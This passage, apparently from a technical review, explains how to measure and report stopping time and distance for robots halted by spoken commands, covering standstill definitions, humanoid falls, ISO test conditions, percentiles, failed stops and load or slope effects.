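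The dwell time keeps the measurement from ending while the arm is still rebounding. A long arm bends slightly as it brakes, then swings back, and its speed passes through zero each time it changes direction. Suppose the tip swings 2 mm to either side five times a second. Its speed peaks at about 63 mm/s but stays below 10 mm/s for about a hundredth of a second around each turning point. A program that accepted the first reading below 10 mm/s would end the measurement mid-swing. The dwell time should last at least half a cycle, here 0.1 s, because the tip reaches its highest speed once every half-cycle.

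Authors should count standstill from the start of the dwell time. Counting from the end adds the dwell to every result. A dwell of 200 ms would nearly double the 210 ms that Xiao and Cossovich measured up to the last joint motion of their small arm.

The clock should stop only when every axis is still, because the axes don't all stop together. For the IRB 14050, a seven-axis arm, ABB gives category 0 stopping times of 0.37 s for two axes and 0.40 s for two others, at maximum speed, reach and load. It warns that the other three may move slightly after the stop because of gravity and inertia. Those three are nearest the gripper, the part a person is most likely to be close to. Anyone who used ABB's times for the whole arm could stop the clock while the gripper was still moving.

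Gravity can also make an arm sag once it loses torque, because a mechanical brake takes a moment to grip. If the brake took 50 ms, an unsupported load would fall about 1.2 cm (half of 9.81 m/s² × 0.05² s²). Gearbox friction would reduce this on a real arm. The sag may happen in a joint that was still before the stop, so anyone who records only the moving joint can easily miss it. Synapticon advises slowing a vertical axis under control before applying its brake.

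A robot may also stop and then start moving again. If a spoken stop sets the speed to zero but leaves the rest of a batch of motion commands queued, the robot may pause only until it reads the next command. Clearing the queue may not prevent this, because the model could have been computing another batch when the person spoke.

No reasonable dwell time would catch this, so the author has to keep watching after the robot comes to rest, for at least as long as the longest batch plus the time the model takes to produce a new one. With a 1.6 s batch and a model that needs 0.5 s, that is 2.1 s. If the robot moves again in that time without a new instruction, the first pause was not a stop and the clock should keep running. A latch prevents the problem by blocking all motion until a person releases it, as with the robot arm described above, which stayed stopped until its user said "OKAY".

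For an arm, a full definition of standstill might require that every joint turns at less than 1° per second for 0.2 s and that none moves more than 0.5° from its position during the following 3 s. Standstill is then the start of the 0.2 s. These values are only an example, since a surgical instrument needs tighter limits than a warehouse robot. The author should choose the limits before looking at the results.

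### Robots that fall without power

A wheeled base or a factory arm with good brakes stays put when the power goes off, but a walking humanoid falls over because its motors have to correct its balance constantly, even when it is standing still.

Machinery-safety standards are based on the assumption that a machine is safe once it has no power. For a humanoid, removing power creates a new hazard, and the safe state depends on balancing software that no one has certified for the purpose. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

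The Siemens team built a factory cell to find out where certification fails. A Unitree G1 humanoid walked between two workstations in a space of about 3 m by 1.5 m and moved a one-inch cube. A conveyor partly enclosed the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop button, an industrial safety controller wirelessly sent the robot a stop message. Software on the robot received the message and commanded the walking program to bring the robot to a balanced halt. The robot could not move again until an operator acknowledged the stop.

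Engineers have established methods for calculating how often the light curtain, the controller, the wireless safety protocol and the last part of an ordinary emergency stop will fail dangerously. In a Siemens reference design, that last part is two monitored switches that cut the motor power, with a calculated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Instead of these switches, the humanoid has ordinary onboard computing and balancing software, for which nobody has a failure rate. The team could therefore locate the gap between the program that receives the stop message and the software that keeps the robot upright.

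### What the Siemens team timed

Ding, Cui and colleagues label each term in their timing budget "specified" if it comes from a data sheet, "configured" if an engineer set it in software, or "measured" if the team recorded it on the demonstrator.

| Stage | Time | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Specified |
| Safety input and its filter | 4–10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller's program cycle | 15–40 ms | Measured |
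| Wireless message | 30–39 ms | Measured |
| Longest wait for a valid message | 192 ms | Configured |
| Software on the robot receives the message | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a halt | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured from video |

The labels are good practice for spoken stops too, where a configured silence limit and a measured computing time often appear side by side. They also let readers check the total. The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 s, which matches the sum of the longest times if the wireless message takes 39 ms. But a message could take up to 192 ms before the robot treated the link as lost and stopped by itself, which brings the sum to about 1.27 s. At a walking speed of 1600 mm/s, the extra 153 ms adds roughly 25 cm to the separation distance.

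Even the shorter total requires about 1.8 m for the approaching person alone, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The team's formula for the robot's own movement is overly cautious because it assumes the robot moves at full speed for the whole response time, including the time it takes to halt, and then adds the braking distance. For a robot that slowed evenly from 0.5 m/s over 1.0 s, the formula would give 0.81 m, although the robot would travel only 0.31 m.

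The halt takes up more than 80% of the total at both ends of the range, so it is the figure that matters most. It is also the least certain, because the paper does not state how many stops the range covers or how fast the robot was walking. The team planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several situations, such as a person entering while the robot walks or picks up the cube, and leaves a full curve of stopping distance against speed to a later study.

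The clearest results come from 12 trials in which the team broke the communication link. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the wired connection or stopped the safety controller, three times each. The robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s in every trial without falling. The paper describes these times as matching its budget. The lower figure does match, but 192 ms plus the longest halt of 1.0 s is 1.19 s, about 0.1 s less than the slowest trial took. A robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still get through 12 trials without falling about 28% of the time.

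None of these stops began with a spoken command, but a spoken stop would have to end the same way. If the G1 replaced the invented base and started to halt 1.30 s after the word ended, it would come to rest 1.6 to 2.3 s after the word ended.

### When a legged robot has stopped

A humanoid's stopping time depends partly on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. A spoken stop can come at any point in the stride, so stopping times will vary even if the software always responds at the same speed. Ding, Cui and colleagues recommend basing the safety distance on the slowest case, a command that arrives in mid-step.

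Stopping too sharply can leave the robot unable to recover its balance, so the team wants the shortest stop that avoids this.

Torque removal makes no sense as the end event here, because the motors must keep working after a successful stop. The Siemens team tentatively compares the halt to a category 1 stop and wants to verify whether and when the robot loses power. Category 2, in which the power stays on, seems a closer match.

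The clock should stop when the robot reaches a balanced standstill. The speed threshold has to allow for the slight sway of a standing robot. The definition also needs a condition on posture, because a humanoid lying on the floor is motionless too. An author could require the robot to be upright, with its feet in place, and to take no further step during the watching period. A step half a second after an apparent halt would mean the robot had still been recovering its balance.

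Standstill doesn't remove all the risk from a humanoid, because its balancing software could fail a minute later. The designer of its workspace may need to keep people out of its falling range even after it has stopped, so the idea of intended risk reduction is still useful to them.

### The standard in preparation

ISO is writing a safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. According to BSI's notice of the proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of mobility, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial settings.

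ISO had a working draft of the standard in June 2025 and by June 2026 had opened consultation on a committee draft, an early stage at which the requirements can still change. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, gave a target publication date of about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). She said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard.

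Many robots that people stop by voice will fall outside the draft's scope. It excludes homes, hospitals and other non-industrial places, as well as robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, such as by remote control. The second exclusion could rule out a legged robot that a person steers entirely by spoken commands, but one that plans its own route and takes only "stop" as a spoken command would probably qualify.

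## Maximum, median or percentile, and what to do with failed stops

Researchers have to summarize many trials in one or two numbers. Machinery-safety engineers use the slowest of a few trials. Human-interaction researchers usually give a median and quartiles, and some researchers who test language models add a 95th percentile, the value that 95% of trials do not exceed. Suppose a robot stops in about 1.3 s in most trials, takes 4 s in a few, and drives on in one or two. The median would be about 1.3 s and the slowest stop 4 s, but a reader given only those numbers would not know that the robot sometimes failed to stop.

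### Why the practices differ

According to Pilz, ISO 13855:2024 takes the highest of ten measurements as the overall system response time. The 2010 edition advised taking at least ten measurements and using the highest result or the mean plus three standard deviations, whichever was greater. Because an extreme result also raises the standard deviation, the highest of exactly ten results cannot be more than about 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. With ten measurements, the older advice therefore always led to the mean plus three standard deviations. If Pilz's summary is complete, the new rule is slightly more lenient.

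For a machine with good brakes, the two rules give nearly the same answer. If ten stops take between 272 and 291 ms, with a mean of 280 ms and a standard deviation of 5.4 ms, the older rule gives 296 ms and the newer one 291 ms. At walking speed, the difference adds less than 1 cm to the separation distance.

Ten trials are few, but the engineer chooses their conditions deliberately. The 2010 edition recommends sending the stop signal at the point in the motion that gives the longest stopping time, which is usually at maximum speed. The engineer also considers the weight of the tool, the temperature and the age of the components. This leaves only small causes of variation, and industrial arms can repeat their movements very closely. In a positioning test in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025), a UR10e arm had an average displacement of 0.017 mm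 in each of three runs, while a Unitree G1 humanoid gave noticeably different results each time. The test did not involve stopping, but it suggests that ten trials describe an arm much better than a humanoid.

With speech, nobody knows in advance whether the worst case will be an unfamiliar accent, a noisy compressor, an overloaded server or something else. Response times also tend to have a long tail, with most close together and a few far slower. In the benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues, the software retried refused requests up to ten times and waited up to 60 s between attempts, so a single command could in principle take minutes. The 95th percentile for GPT-4o-mini was about three times its median. The benchmark can measure the tail because it has 500 commands per condition, of which 25 lie beyond the 95th percentile. In a study with 20 trials, the 95th percentile depends almost entirely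 on the slowest one or two.

Medians suit interaction studies, which mostly compare one way of controlling a robot with another, because a single very slow trial barely moves the median. But half of all stops take longer than the median. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) gives a median of 0.22 s from detected contact to a complete stop, during which the arm travelled a median of 1.5 cm. These figures describe a typical contact well, but anyone deciding whether the arm could crush a hand would also need the times and distances for the slower stops.

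An average has the same weakness. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* averages the stop times from 20 entries into the danger zone in each test, and compares the averages with a calculated 85.8 ms until a collision. It concludes that the robot can be guaranteed to stop in time. The averages cannot support that, because individual stops may have taken longer than 85.8 ms. In the 2010 edition, ISO warned against using the mean alone for this reason, and allowed it only where equipment monitors the stopping time.

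### How many trials a percentile needs

A single trial has a 95% chance of being no slower than the true 95th percentile. The chance that this holds for all of ten independent trials is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the slowest of the ten has only about a 40% chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile.

To be 95% confident that the slowest trial exceeds the 95th percentile, a researcher needs enough trials, n, for 0.95ⁿ to be 0.05 or less. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so 59 trials are enough. The same calculation works for other percentiles:

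| True percentile | Chance that the highest of ten exceeds it | Trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50th (median) | 99.9% | 5 |
| 90th | 65% | 29 |
| 95th | 40% | 59 |
| 99th | 10% | 299 |
| 99.9th | 1% | 2,995 |

The slowest of 59 trials is a cautious upper limit on the 95th percentile. It usually lies near the 98th or 99th, so an author should not present it as the best estimate of the 95th.

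The older ISO rule achieved about as much with ten trials. If stopping times follow a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve), the mean plus three standard deviations of ten results exceeds the true 95th percentile about 95% of the time. The rule needs 49 fewer trials because it assumes this distribution. That assumption is reasonable for a machine whose brakes vary slightly from one stop to the next, but not for spoken stops with a long tail of slow ones. If one spoken stop in twenty takes more than 3 s, ten trials will miss all such stops about 60% of the time, and the standard deviation will then be too small.

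### Many trials from few speakers

These sample sizes assume that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Repeated trials by the same few speakers break this assumption. If a recogniser performs poorly on someone's accent, it will probably do so in all of that person's trials. A test with 59 stops by one person can give a good estimate for that person but little information about anyone else.

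Survey statisticians use a simple formula to estimate how many independent trials a clustered sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials and m the number per speaker. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between speakers. The formula was made for averages and proportions, so it is only a rough guide for percentiles.

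Suppose ten speakers say "stop" five times each and ρ is 0.2. The 50 trials are then equivalent to about 28 independent ones. If they say it 30 times each, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 44. However often they repeat the command, the effective number stays below 10 / 0.2 = 50, so these ten speakers cannot supply the equivalent of 59 independent trials.

Ding and colleagues collected 50 spoken stops per study from ten people. They note that repeated trials are not independent participant samples, so they report no significance tests for the wider population and no confidence intervals for participants. They do not give separate results for each speaker, so readers cannot estimate ρ.

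Software can produce clusters too. In five identical sessions of 100 commands, Bajrami and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini broke the safety rules 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 times. The average of 3.8 resembles none of the sessions, and a tester who ran only one could have reported no violations or 13. These counts measure rule violations, but delays also cluster when a server is busy or when response times grow during a session, as they did in the same team's test without prompt caching.

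Authors can deal with clustering by publishing the results for each speaker and session. They can also use a cluster bootstrap to put a range around a percentile. A program draws speakers at random from those who took part, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each speaker's trials. It then recalculates the percentile and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated percentiles shows how much the result depends on who took part, although with ten speakers it is only a rough guide.

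### Trials in which the robot does not stop

A failed stop has no finite stopping time. When the speech system misses difficult commands, leaving out the failed stops makes the robot look faster, because the remaining commands are probably the clear ones. A better method is to sort all the trials from fastest to slowest, with the failures at the end.

One more failure can determine whether the 95th percentile is finite, as the two sets of spoken stops in the study by Ding and colleagues show. With 50 attempts, the 95th percentile is the 48th value, because 0.95 × 50 is 47.5, rounded up. In the command study, which timed the robot from the end of the word, 48 stops succeeded, so the 48th value is the slowest success. In the task study, which timed it from the cue, 47 succeeded, so the 48th value is a failure and the 95th percentile is not finite. Some statistics programs interpolate between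 the 47th and 48th values, which gives a time close to the slowest success in the command study and still no finite time in the task study.

If more than 5% of commands fail, there is no time by which 95% of them have stopped the robot. In a set of 50 trials, a third failure can therefore change the 95th percentile from a few seconds to infinity. The median would not reveal the problem, because two or three failures shift it by only about one place in the sorted list.

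The 48 successes also do not establish a finite 95th percentile for the robot in general. Even if the trials were independent, two failures in 50 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of commands fail, researchers need 59 trials without a failure, 93 with no more than one, or 124 with no more than two. The slowest success in such a test is also an upper limit for the 95th percentile. With a larger test, researchers can therefore count an occasional failure instead of leaving it out.

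### Time limits and interrupted trials

Every trial needs a time limit. If the limit is 10 s and the robot is still moving at the end, statisticians call its stopping time censored, meaning that it is known only to be longer than 10 s.

Recording a failure as a stop at the time limit makes the average depend on the limit. Suppose 47 stops take 2 s each and three fail. The average is 2.48 s with a limit of 10 s and 3.68 s with a limit of 30 s, although the robot behaved in the same way. An average of only the successful stops also depends on the limit, because a shorter limit turns the slowest successes into failures and so lowers the average. Authors should therefore choose the limit before the first trial, perhaps from the clear floor available, and report it with the number of failures.

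Some trials end before the limit because an experimenter presses the emergency stop. Standard methods for censored data assume that the reason for ending a trial early is unrelated to how long the robot would have kept moving. That assumption doesn't hold here, because people intervene when the robot is about to hit something. The author should count such a trial as a failure and record when the intervention happened.

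A program can also cut a trial short. In the benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues, the limit of 20 function calls per command ended 21 commands, all in two of the five Gemini sessions with a shortened history. The time recorded for those commands is the time until the limit cut the model off, not the time it would have taken to finish by itself. Unless an author marks such commands, they look like completed ones.

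Testers should exclude a trial from the results only if the measurement itself failed, for example because the camera stopped recording. In the 2010 edition, ISO likewise advised engineers to keep outliers unless they could safely attribute them to a measurement error. A recogniser missing a quiet "stop" is not a measurement error, so that trial should stay in the results.

### A curve of robots stopped by a given time

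A cumulative curve can show the delays and the failures together. For each time t, it gives the share of all trials in which the robot had come to rest by then. If some stops fail, the curve levels off below 100%. The published quartiles from Ding and colleagues are enough to sketch one for spoken stops timed from the cue:

| Time since cue (s) | Share of the 47 successful stops | Share of all 50 attempts |
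|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 25% | 23.5% |
| 2.18 | 50% | 47% |
| 2.61 | 75% | 70.5% |
| End of trial | 100% | 94% |

After 2.18 s, the median for successful stops, 47% of all commands had stopped the robot. This is slightly less than the half that a reader might assume from the median alone, and the difference would grow with the failure rate. If a robot failed to respond to 30% of commands, only 35% of all commands would have stopped it by the median time for successful stops.

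The curve also lets readers choose a time that suits their own room. A designer with enough floor for three seconds of movement can read it at 3 s, while one with less floor can read it at a shorter time. When two robots' curves cross, which robot is better depends on the time chosen. For example, a robot with a keyword detector might stop within 1 s on 92% of commands and miss the rest, while one with a slower recogniser stops within 3 s on 99%. Comparing only their medians would favour the robot with the detector.

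### When no stop fails

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n unless n is very small.

The small arm that Xiao and Cossovich tested stopped in all 20 trials, so its failure rate could be as high as about 15% by this rule (14% by the exact formula). The humanoid that Liu and colleagues tested stopped in all 30 trials, so its upper limit is about 10%. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a robot misses fewer than one command in a hundred.

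Clustering by speaker weakens these limits too. If all ten speakers in a study succeed every time, the recogniser could still regularly miss the voices of up to 26% of the wider population. More repetitions by the same ten speakers would not reduce that figure.

### Adding the percentiles of separate stages

When researchers have timed each stage separately, they may be tempted to add the 95th percentiles to get one for the whole stop. The result can be too high or too low. Suppose a recogniser and a language model each usually take 0.2 s but occasionally take 1.2 s:

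| Slow runs in each stage | 95th percentile of each stage (s) | Sum of the two (s) | True 95th percentile if stages are independent (s) | True 95th percentile if slow runs coincide (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 4% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

If each stage is slow in 6% of trials, independently of the other, both are slow in only 0.4% of trials. The sum of their 95th percentiles, 2.4 s, is therefore one second too high. If each stage is slow in 4% of trials, neither stage's 95th percentile reflects the slow trials. But at least one stage is slow in 7.8% of trials, so the 95th percentile of the total time is 1.4 s and the sum is one second too low. The sum is correct if both stages are always slow in the same trials, perhaps because they share a network connection.

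Maximum times avoid this problem because, if no stage takes longer than its maximum, the whole stop can't take longer than their sum. Safety engineers rely on this when they combine data from different manufacturers. For mechanical power presses, the *Machine Guarding eTool* from OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, adds the machine's worst-case stopping time to the response times of the control system and the sensor. It also adds an allowance for variations in normal stopping time where a brake monitor is fitted.

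Researchers who have only percentiles for each stage can still calculate a safe upper limit for the whole stop by dividing the permitted 5% among the stages. With five stages, they would add the five 99th percentiles. Each stage exceeds its 99th percentile in 1% of trials, so at least one stage does so in no more than 5% of trials, whether or not the slow runs coincide. Each 99th percentile needs 299 independent trials for 95% confidence, and more if all five limits must hold together with that confidence. Timing the whole stop directly needs only 59 trials for its 95th percentile and includes any delay between the stages.

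### Percentiles and guaranteed limits

A safety engineer may object that a percentile cannot replace a guaranteed bound. A robot that received 20 spoken stops a day would exceed its 95th percentile about once a day. ISO defines response time as a maximum, and the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 does not apply to machines whose stopping performance "cannot be predicted". More trials would not provide a guaranteed bound either, because even 299 successful stops in a quiet laboratory could not guarantee a stop beside a noisy machine.

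The longest of ten stops is not by itself a guaranteed upper limit, because an eleventh stop under the same conditions has a one-in-eleven chance of being longer than all of them. The figure is dependable because of other protections, including the physics of the brakes, the deliberately unfavourable test, the tolerances, and regular checks for wear. A spoken stop through ordinary software has few of these.

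The objection is therefore sound where the figure determines how close people may come to a machine. An engineer should not put the 95th percentile of a spoken stop into the separation formula in place of T. Percentiles still belong in a paper, though, because users need to know how often a spoken stop is late or fails, even when a laser scanner protects them. Bajrami and colleagues similarly conclude that tests can bound how often a language model breaks a safety rule but cannot certify that it never will.

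They also recommend a watchdog, a separate timer that can interrupt a model stuck in an endless loop. A designer could do the same for spoken stops by starting a timer whenever the microphone picks up speech and halting the robot if the software has not interpreted the speech within one second. This would keep a slow language model from delaying the halt beyond that limit, but the robot would sometimes stop unnecessarily. The timer would not help if the microphone never picked up the command, or if the software misrecognized "stop" as another word before the second was up.

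## Stopping distance and the test conditions it depends on

Suppose two bases both drive at 1.0 m/s and come to rest 1.80 s after the end of the word "stop". The first keeps its speed for 1.70 s and then brakes hard for 0.10 s, so it travels 1.75 m. The second keeps its speed for only 0.30 s and then brakes gently for 1.50 s, so it travels 1.05 m. Their stopping times are identical, but only the first would hit a person standing 1.5 m ahead.

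In the formula given earlier, speed affects the distance much more than the time. The table shows the invented trial at three speeds. In each case, deceleration starts 1.30 s after word end, and the base brakes at 2 m/s².

| Speed (m/s) | Word end to standstill (s) | Travel before braking (cm) | Travel while braking (cm) | Total (cm) | Share due to braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.43 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 34.1 | 5% |
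| 1.0 | 1.80 | 130 | 25 | 155 | 16% |
| 2.0 | 2.30 | 260 | 100 | 360 | 28% |

From the first row to the last, the stopping time rises by about 60% and the stopping distance more than tenfold. An author who tested only at 0.25 m/s could publish a time that also looks reasonable for a faster robot, and readers would not know that the faster robot might travel 3.6 m after the spoken stop.

In every row, the robot covers most of the distance during the delay. The distance covered during the delay equals the braking distance when the speed is 2 × deceleration × delay, which is 5.2 m/s here. If the delay is measured from the stop signal, it is only 0.05 s and the two distances are equal at 0.2 m/s, so at ordinary speeds nearly all the distance comes from braking. Industrial test methods therefore concentrate on conditions that affect braking, such as load and posture. A test of a spoken stop has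 to cover those conditions and everything that affects the delay.

### Which distance to report

Makers of industrial arms publish the angle that each joint turns while stopping. An angle suits a data sheet because it doesn't depend on the length of the buyer's tool. To find how far a point on the arm travels, the reader converts the angle to radians and multiplies it by the point's distance from the joint. For example, ABB gives 23° for the first axis of the IRB 14050, a small arm, in a category 0 stop. A point half a metre from the axis moves 20 cm. On an arm with a reach of 3.2 m, the same angle would move the tool 1.28 m.

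The path of the tool is easier to use, since it is already a length and combines the movement of all the joints. The author has to name the point measured, which could be the flange where the tool attaches, the tip of the tool or the far corner of a load. The path length can differ from the change in position. If an arm overshoots by 5 cm and springs back, the path is 10 cm longer but the final position is the same. For judging the danger to a person in the way, the farthest point the arm reached is more useful than either measurement. The elbow may also swing closer to the person than the tool does.

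For a mobile robot, ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2016) defines stopping distance as the maximum distance the platform's origin travels between the initiation of the stop and the full stop. This works well when the robot moves in a straight line, but a robot turning on the spot has a stopping distance of zero, because the standard defines a spin turn as a rotation about that origin. If the robot turns at 90° per second and carries something that extends 0.8 m from its centre, the outer end travels 1.6 m during a delay of 1.30 s. Test reports should therefore also include the distance travelled by the outermost point whenever the robot turns.

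The closest approach to a person is the measure that matters most to them, but it depends as much on where they stand as on the robot. Two laboratories can compare it only if they use the same layout, with a dummy or a line on the floor in place of the person. When the robot doesn't stop in time, its speed at contact is worth reporting too. If the dummy were 1.40 m ahead of the invented base at word end, the base would brake for only the last 10 cm and hit the dummy at 0.77 m/s.

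A paper about a mobile base should report how far the base's foremost point travels, and a paper about an arm should report the joint angles and the farthest movement of a named point. It is useful to report the closest approach as well, but not instead, because a reader could not convert it for a different room.

### The 33, 66 and 100% grid

Industrial robot makers test stops at fixed fractions of the robot's limits. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, which bases its conditions on the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, sets the speed, load weight and arm extension to 33, 66 and 100% of their maximum. One axis moves at a time, and the stop signal arrives when that axis is at its highest speed, in the middle of its range.

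Three levels each of speed, load and arm extension make 27 combinations for each axis. Epson also tests the rated payload as a fourth load, which makes 36, but its graphs show only the longest result among the three extensions. For category 1 stops, Doosan Robotics varies all three variables for the base and shoulder joints. For the elbow, it keeps the arm fully extended and varies speed and load. It measures category 0 stops only at maximum speed, load and extension.

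A designer can use the grid to look up the conditions closest to the robot's real work, and to avoid assuming that the heaviest load always gives the longest stop. According to ABB's *Product specification IRB 6760* (2026), a lightly loaded arm can gain more speed during the short delay before it brakes, and so travel farther than a heavily loaded one. ABB therefore plots its results against the actual speed at the start of the stop, which may differ from the programmed speed.

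With speech, this delay is much longer. Many arm movements last about a second, so an arm at top speed when the person finishes saying "stop" may be motionless or halfway through its next movement when the stop signal arrives 1.25 s later. The instruction to trigger the stop at full speed is therefore ambiguous for a spoken stop unless the author specifies which of these two events must occur at full speed. The experimenter can use a movement long enough to keep the arm at a steady speed from word end to the stop signal. If the task has only short movements, the experimenter can give the cue at random moments and record the speed at both events.

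### ABB's figures for two large arms

The IRB 6760 is a large arm that loads and unloads presses. ABB sells it in two variants and gives these results for category 0 stops:

| Axis | 200 kg capacity, 3.2 m reach | 150 kg capacity, 3.5 m reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8° in 0.74 s | 32.6° in 0.70 s |
| 2 | 30.0° in 0.49 s | 25.8° in 0.47 s |
| 3 | 23.2° in 0.32 s | 18.4° in 0.30 s |

Axis 1 turns the whole arm about its base, so a point 3.2 m from that axis travels 2.67 m when the arm turns 47.8°. The second variant appears to stop in a shorter distance, but the comparison is uncertain because the largest load listed with its results is 260 kg, well above its stated capacity, which may be a mistake in the document.

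The top speed of axis 1 is 110° per second. In the invented trial, 1.30 s passed between the end of the word and the start of deceleration. At top speed, the arm would turn 143° in that time, three times as far as it would turn while braking. A fence would probably protect anyone within reach better than a faster speech recogniser would.

ABB publishes the category 1 results for this arm as graphs. For the older IRB 760, ABB lists the angles for all three kinds of stop, at maximum speed, load and reach:

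| Axis | Category 0 stop | Category 1 stop | Mains power failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9° | 54.3° | 37.8° |
| 2 | 20.4° | 41.4° | 24.3° |
| 3 | 21.5° | 39.4° | 27.0° |

At 3.2 m from axis 1, the tool travels 1.84 m in 0.75 s during the category 0 stop and 3.03 m in 1.19 s during the category 1 stop. A person in the arm's path therefore needs 1.2 m more room if the stop is controlled (category 1). A paper that reports a stopping distance without the stop category omits a condition that can increase the distance by more than half.

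All these figures are for a single moving axis. In a specification from 2022–2023, ABB warned only that moving several axes could make a stop longer. The 2026 document says "longer or shorter" and adds that users must validate the braking distance for each application. Doosan's conditions describe one mechanism, in which forcing the shoulder or elbow joint to stop can jolt the other and make it slip, because the two turn about parallel axes. Doosan measures that deviation as well.

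ABB tells users to test each robot before it goes into production, with its real load, speed and tools and in its actual environment. It also suggests repeating the test during yearly maintenance. Users press the emergency stop when the axis reaches its top speed, read off the stopping time and distance, and repeat this for every emergency stop button on the installation. A spoken stop would need a similar test for every microphone.

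Emergency stops at high speed or with heavy loads shorten the life of a robot's gearboxes. ABB recommends category 1 stops wherever the risk assessment allows them. A laboratory that wants 59 stops for a 95th percentile could make most of them on a lighter robot or at a lower speed, provided it doesn't present the results as full-speed figures.

### Surface, slope and load for mobile robots

A mobile robot brakes through its wheels, so its stopping distance depends on the floor. For wheeled service robots indoors, ISO specifies a hard, even surface with a coefficient of friction between 0.75 and 1.0, a temperature of 10 to 30 °C and a relative humidity of up to 80%. The robot carries its rated load and travels at its rated speed unless a particular test states otherwise. The general conditions set no limit on slope for the stopping test, but separate tests measure the steepest angle the robot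 can manage and its highest speed on an incline.

ISO describes the stopping test as a measure of how reliably the robot can navigate and warns that none of the standard's criteria are meant to verify safety. The test's start event, "the initiation of the stop", is as ambiguous for speech as the one in ISO 13855.

The safety standard ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses. *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, describes the first edition. The earlier European standard required only that the sensors generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before any rigid part of the truck or its load touches a stationary person. This means that the closest approach must be greater than zero, and that the sensors and brakes must be tested together.

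The person in that requirement is stationary. According to TÜV Rheinland, the standard does not cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path, when a bystander might well shout "stop". The control systems for braking and for detecting people must both reach performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades. In one type of zone, the truck may switch off its detection of people but must then slow to 0.3 m/s. At that speed, the invented base would travel 41 cm after word end.

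The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), does not apply to trucks in public zones or to remotely controlled trucks. It states that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safety, and it has separate clauses on braking, stability, tests for detecting people and the floor details that belong in the instruction handbook. Any exact values for surface, slope and load in the braking requirements are in the paid part of the standard.

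A brake standard for industrial trucks shows how strict test conditions can be. The superseded edition (ISO, 1996) called for a dry, clean and smooth surface of concrete, asphalt or similar, a gradient of no more than 0.5%, and a truck loaded to its rated capacity. The later edition, ISO's *Powered industrial trucks and tractors — Brake performance and component strength* (2020), excludes braking in emergencies, such as after someone presses the emergency switch, so a truck could pass this brake test without anyone having measured an emergency stop.

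ASTM (2023), a standards organisation, describes a 2012 American standard for industrial vehicles that tests obstacle detection at two speeds, 50% and 100% of rated speed. In its own method for testing obstacle sensors, ASTM defines stopping distance as the distance the vehicle needs to stop after detecting an obstruction. It uses "stop time" for the moment the vehicle stops, whereas a robot maker's "stop time" is a duration.

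The calculations in the next table show why the surface, slope and load need reporting. They assume that the hypothetical base drives at 1.0 m/s and that its brakes supply a fixed force, which slows the empty base at 2 m/s² on a level floor.

| Condition | Deceleration (m/s²) | Braking distance (m) | Total from word end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, level, good grip | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| Downhill slope of 5% | 1.51 | 0.33 | 1.63 |
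| Slippery floor, friction coefficient 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.34 | 1.64 |
| Load equal to the base's own weight | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| The same load on the 5% slope | 0.51 | 0.98 | 2.28 |

The load halves the deceleration because the same force has to slow twice the mass. The slope reduces deceleration by about 0.49 m/s² regardless of mass, a quarter of the empty base's deceleration and half of the loaded one's. Together, the load and slope nearly quadruple the braking distance, although the slope alone adds only 8 cm. A controller that regulates speed could compensate by braking harder, until it reached the limit of the motors or the wheels' grip.

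A test on the ISO surface would not reveal that the wheels might slide on a wet, polished floor. Slowing at 2 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.2, far below the 0.75 that ISO requires, so the wheels would grip the test surface.

### The conditions that speech adds

None of these stopping tests involves a microphone. A report of a spoken stop also needs to describe the additional conditions that can lengthen the delay or cause the robot to miss the command.

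| Condition | What to record | Possible effect on the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Type of sound and its level at the microphone | Other voices can keep a silence timer from running out |
| Microphone distance | Position of the speaker and microphone when the command begins | A distant voice is quieter and contains more echo |
| Speaker and accent | Number of speakers, their languages and accents, and results for each | The recogniser may regularly miss some people |
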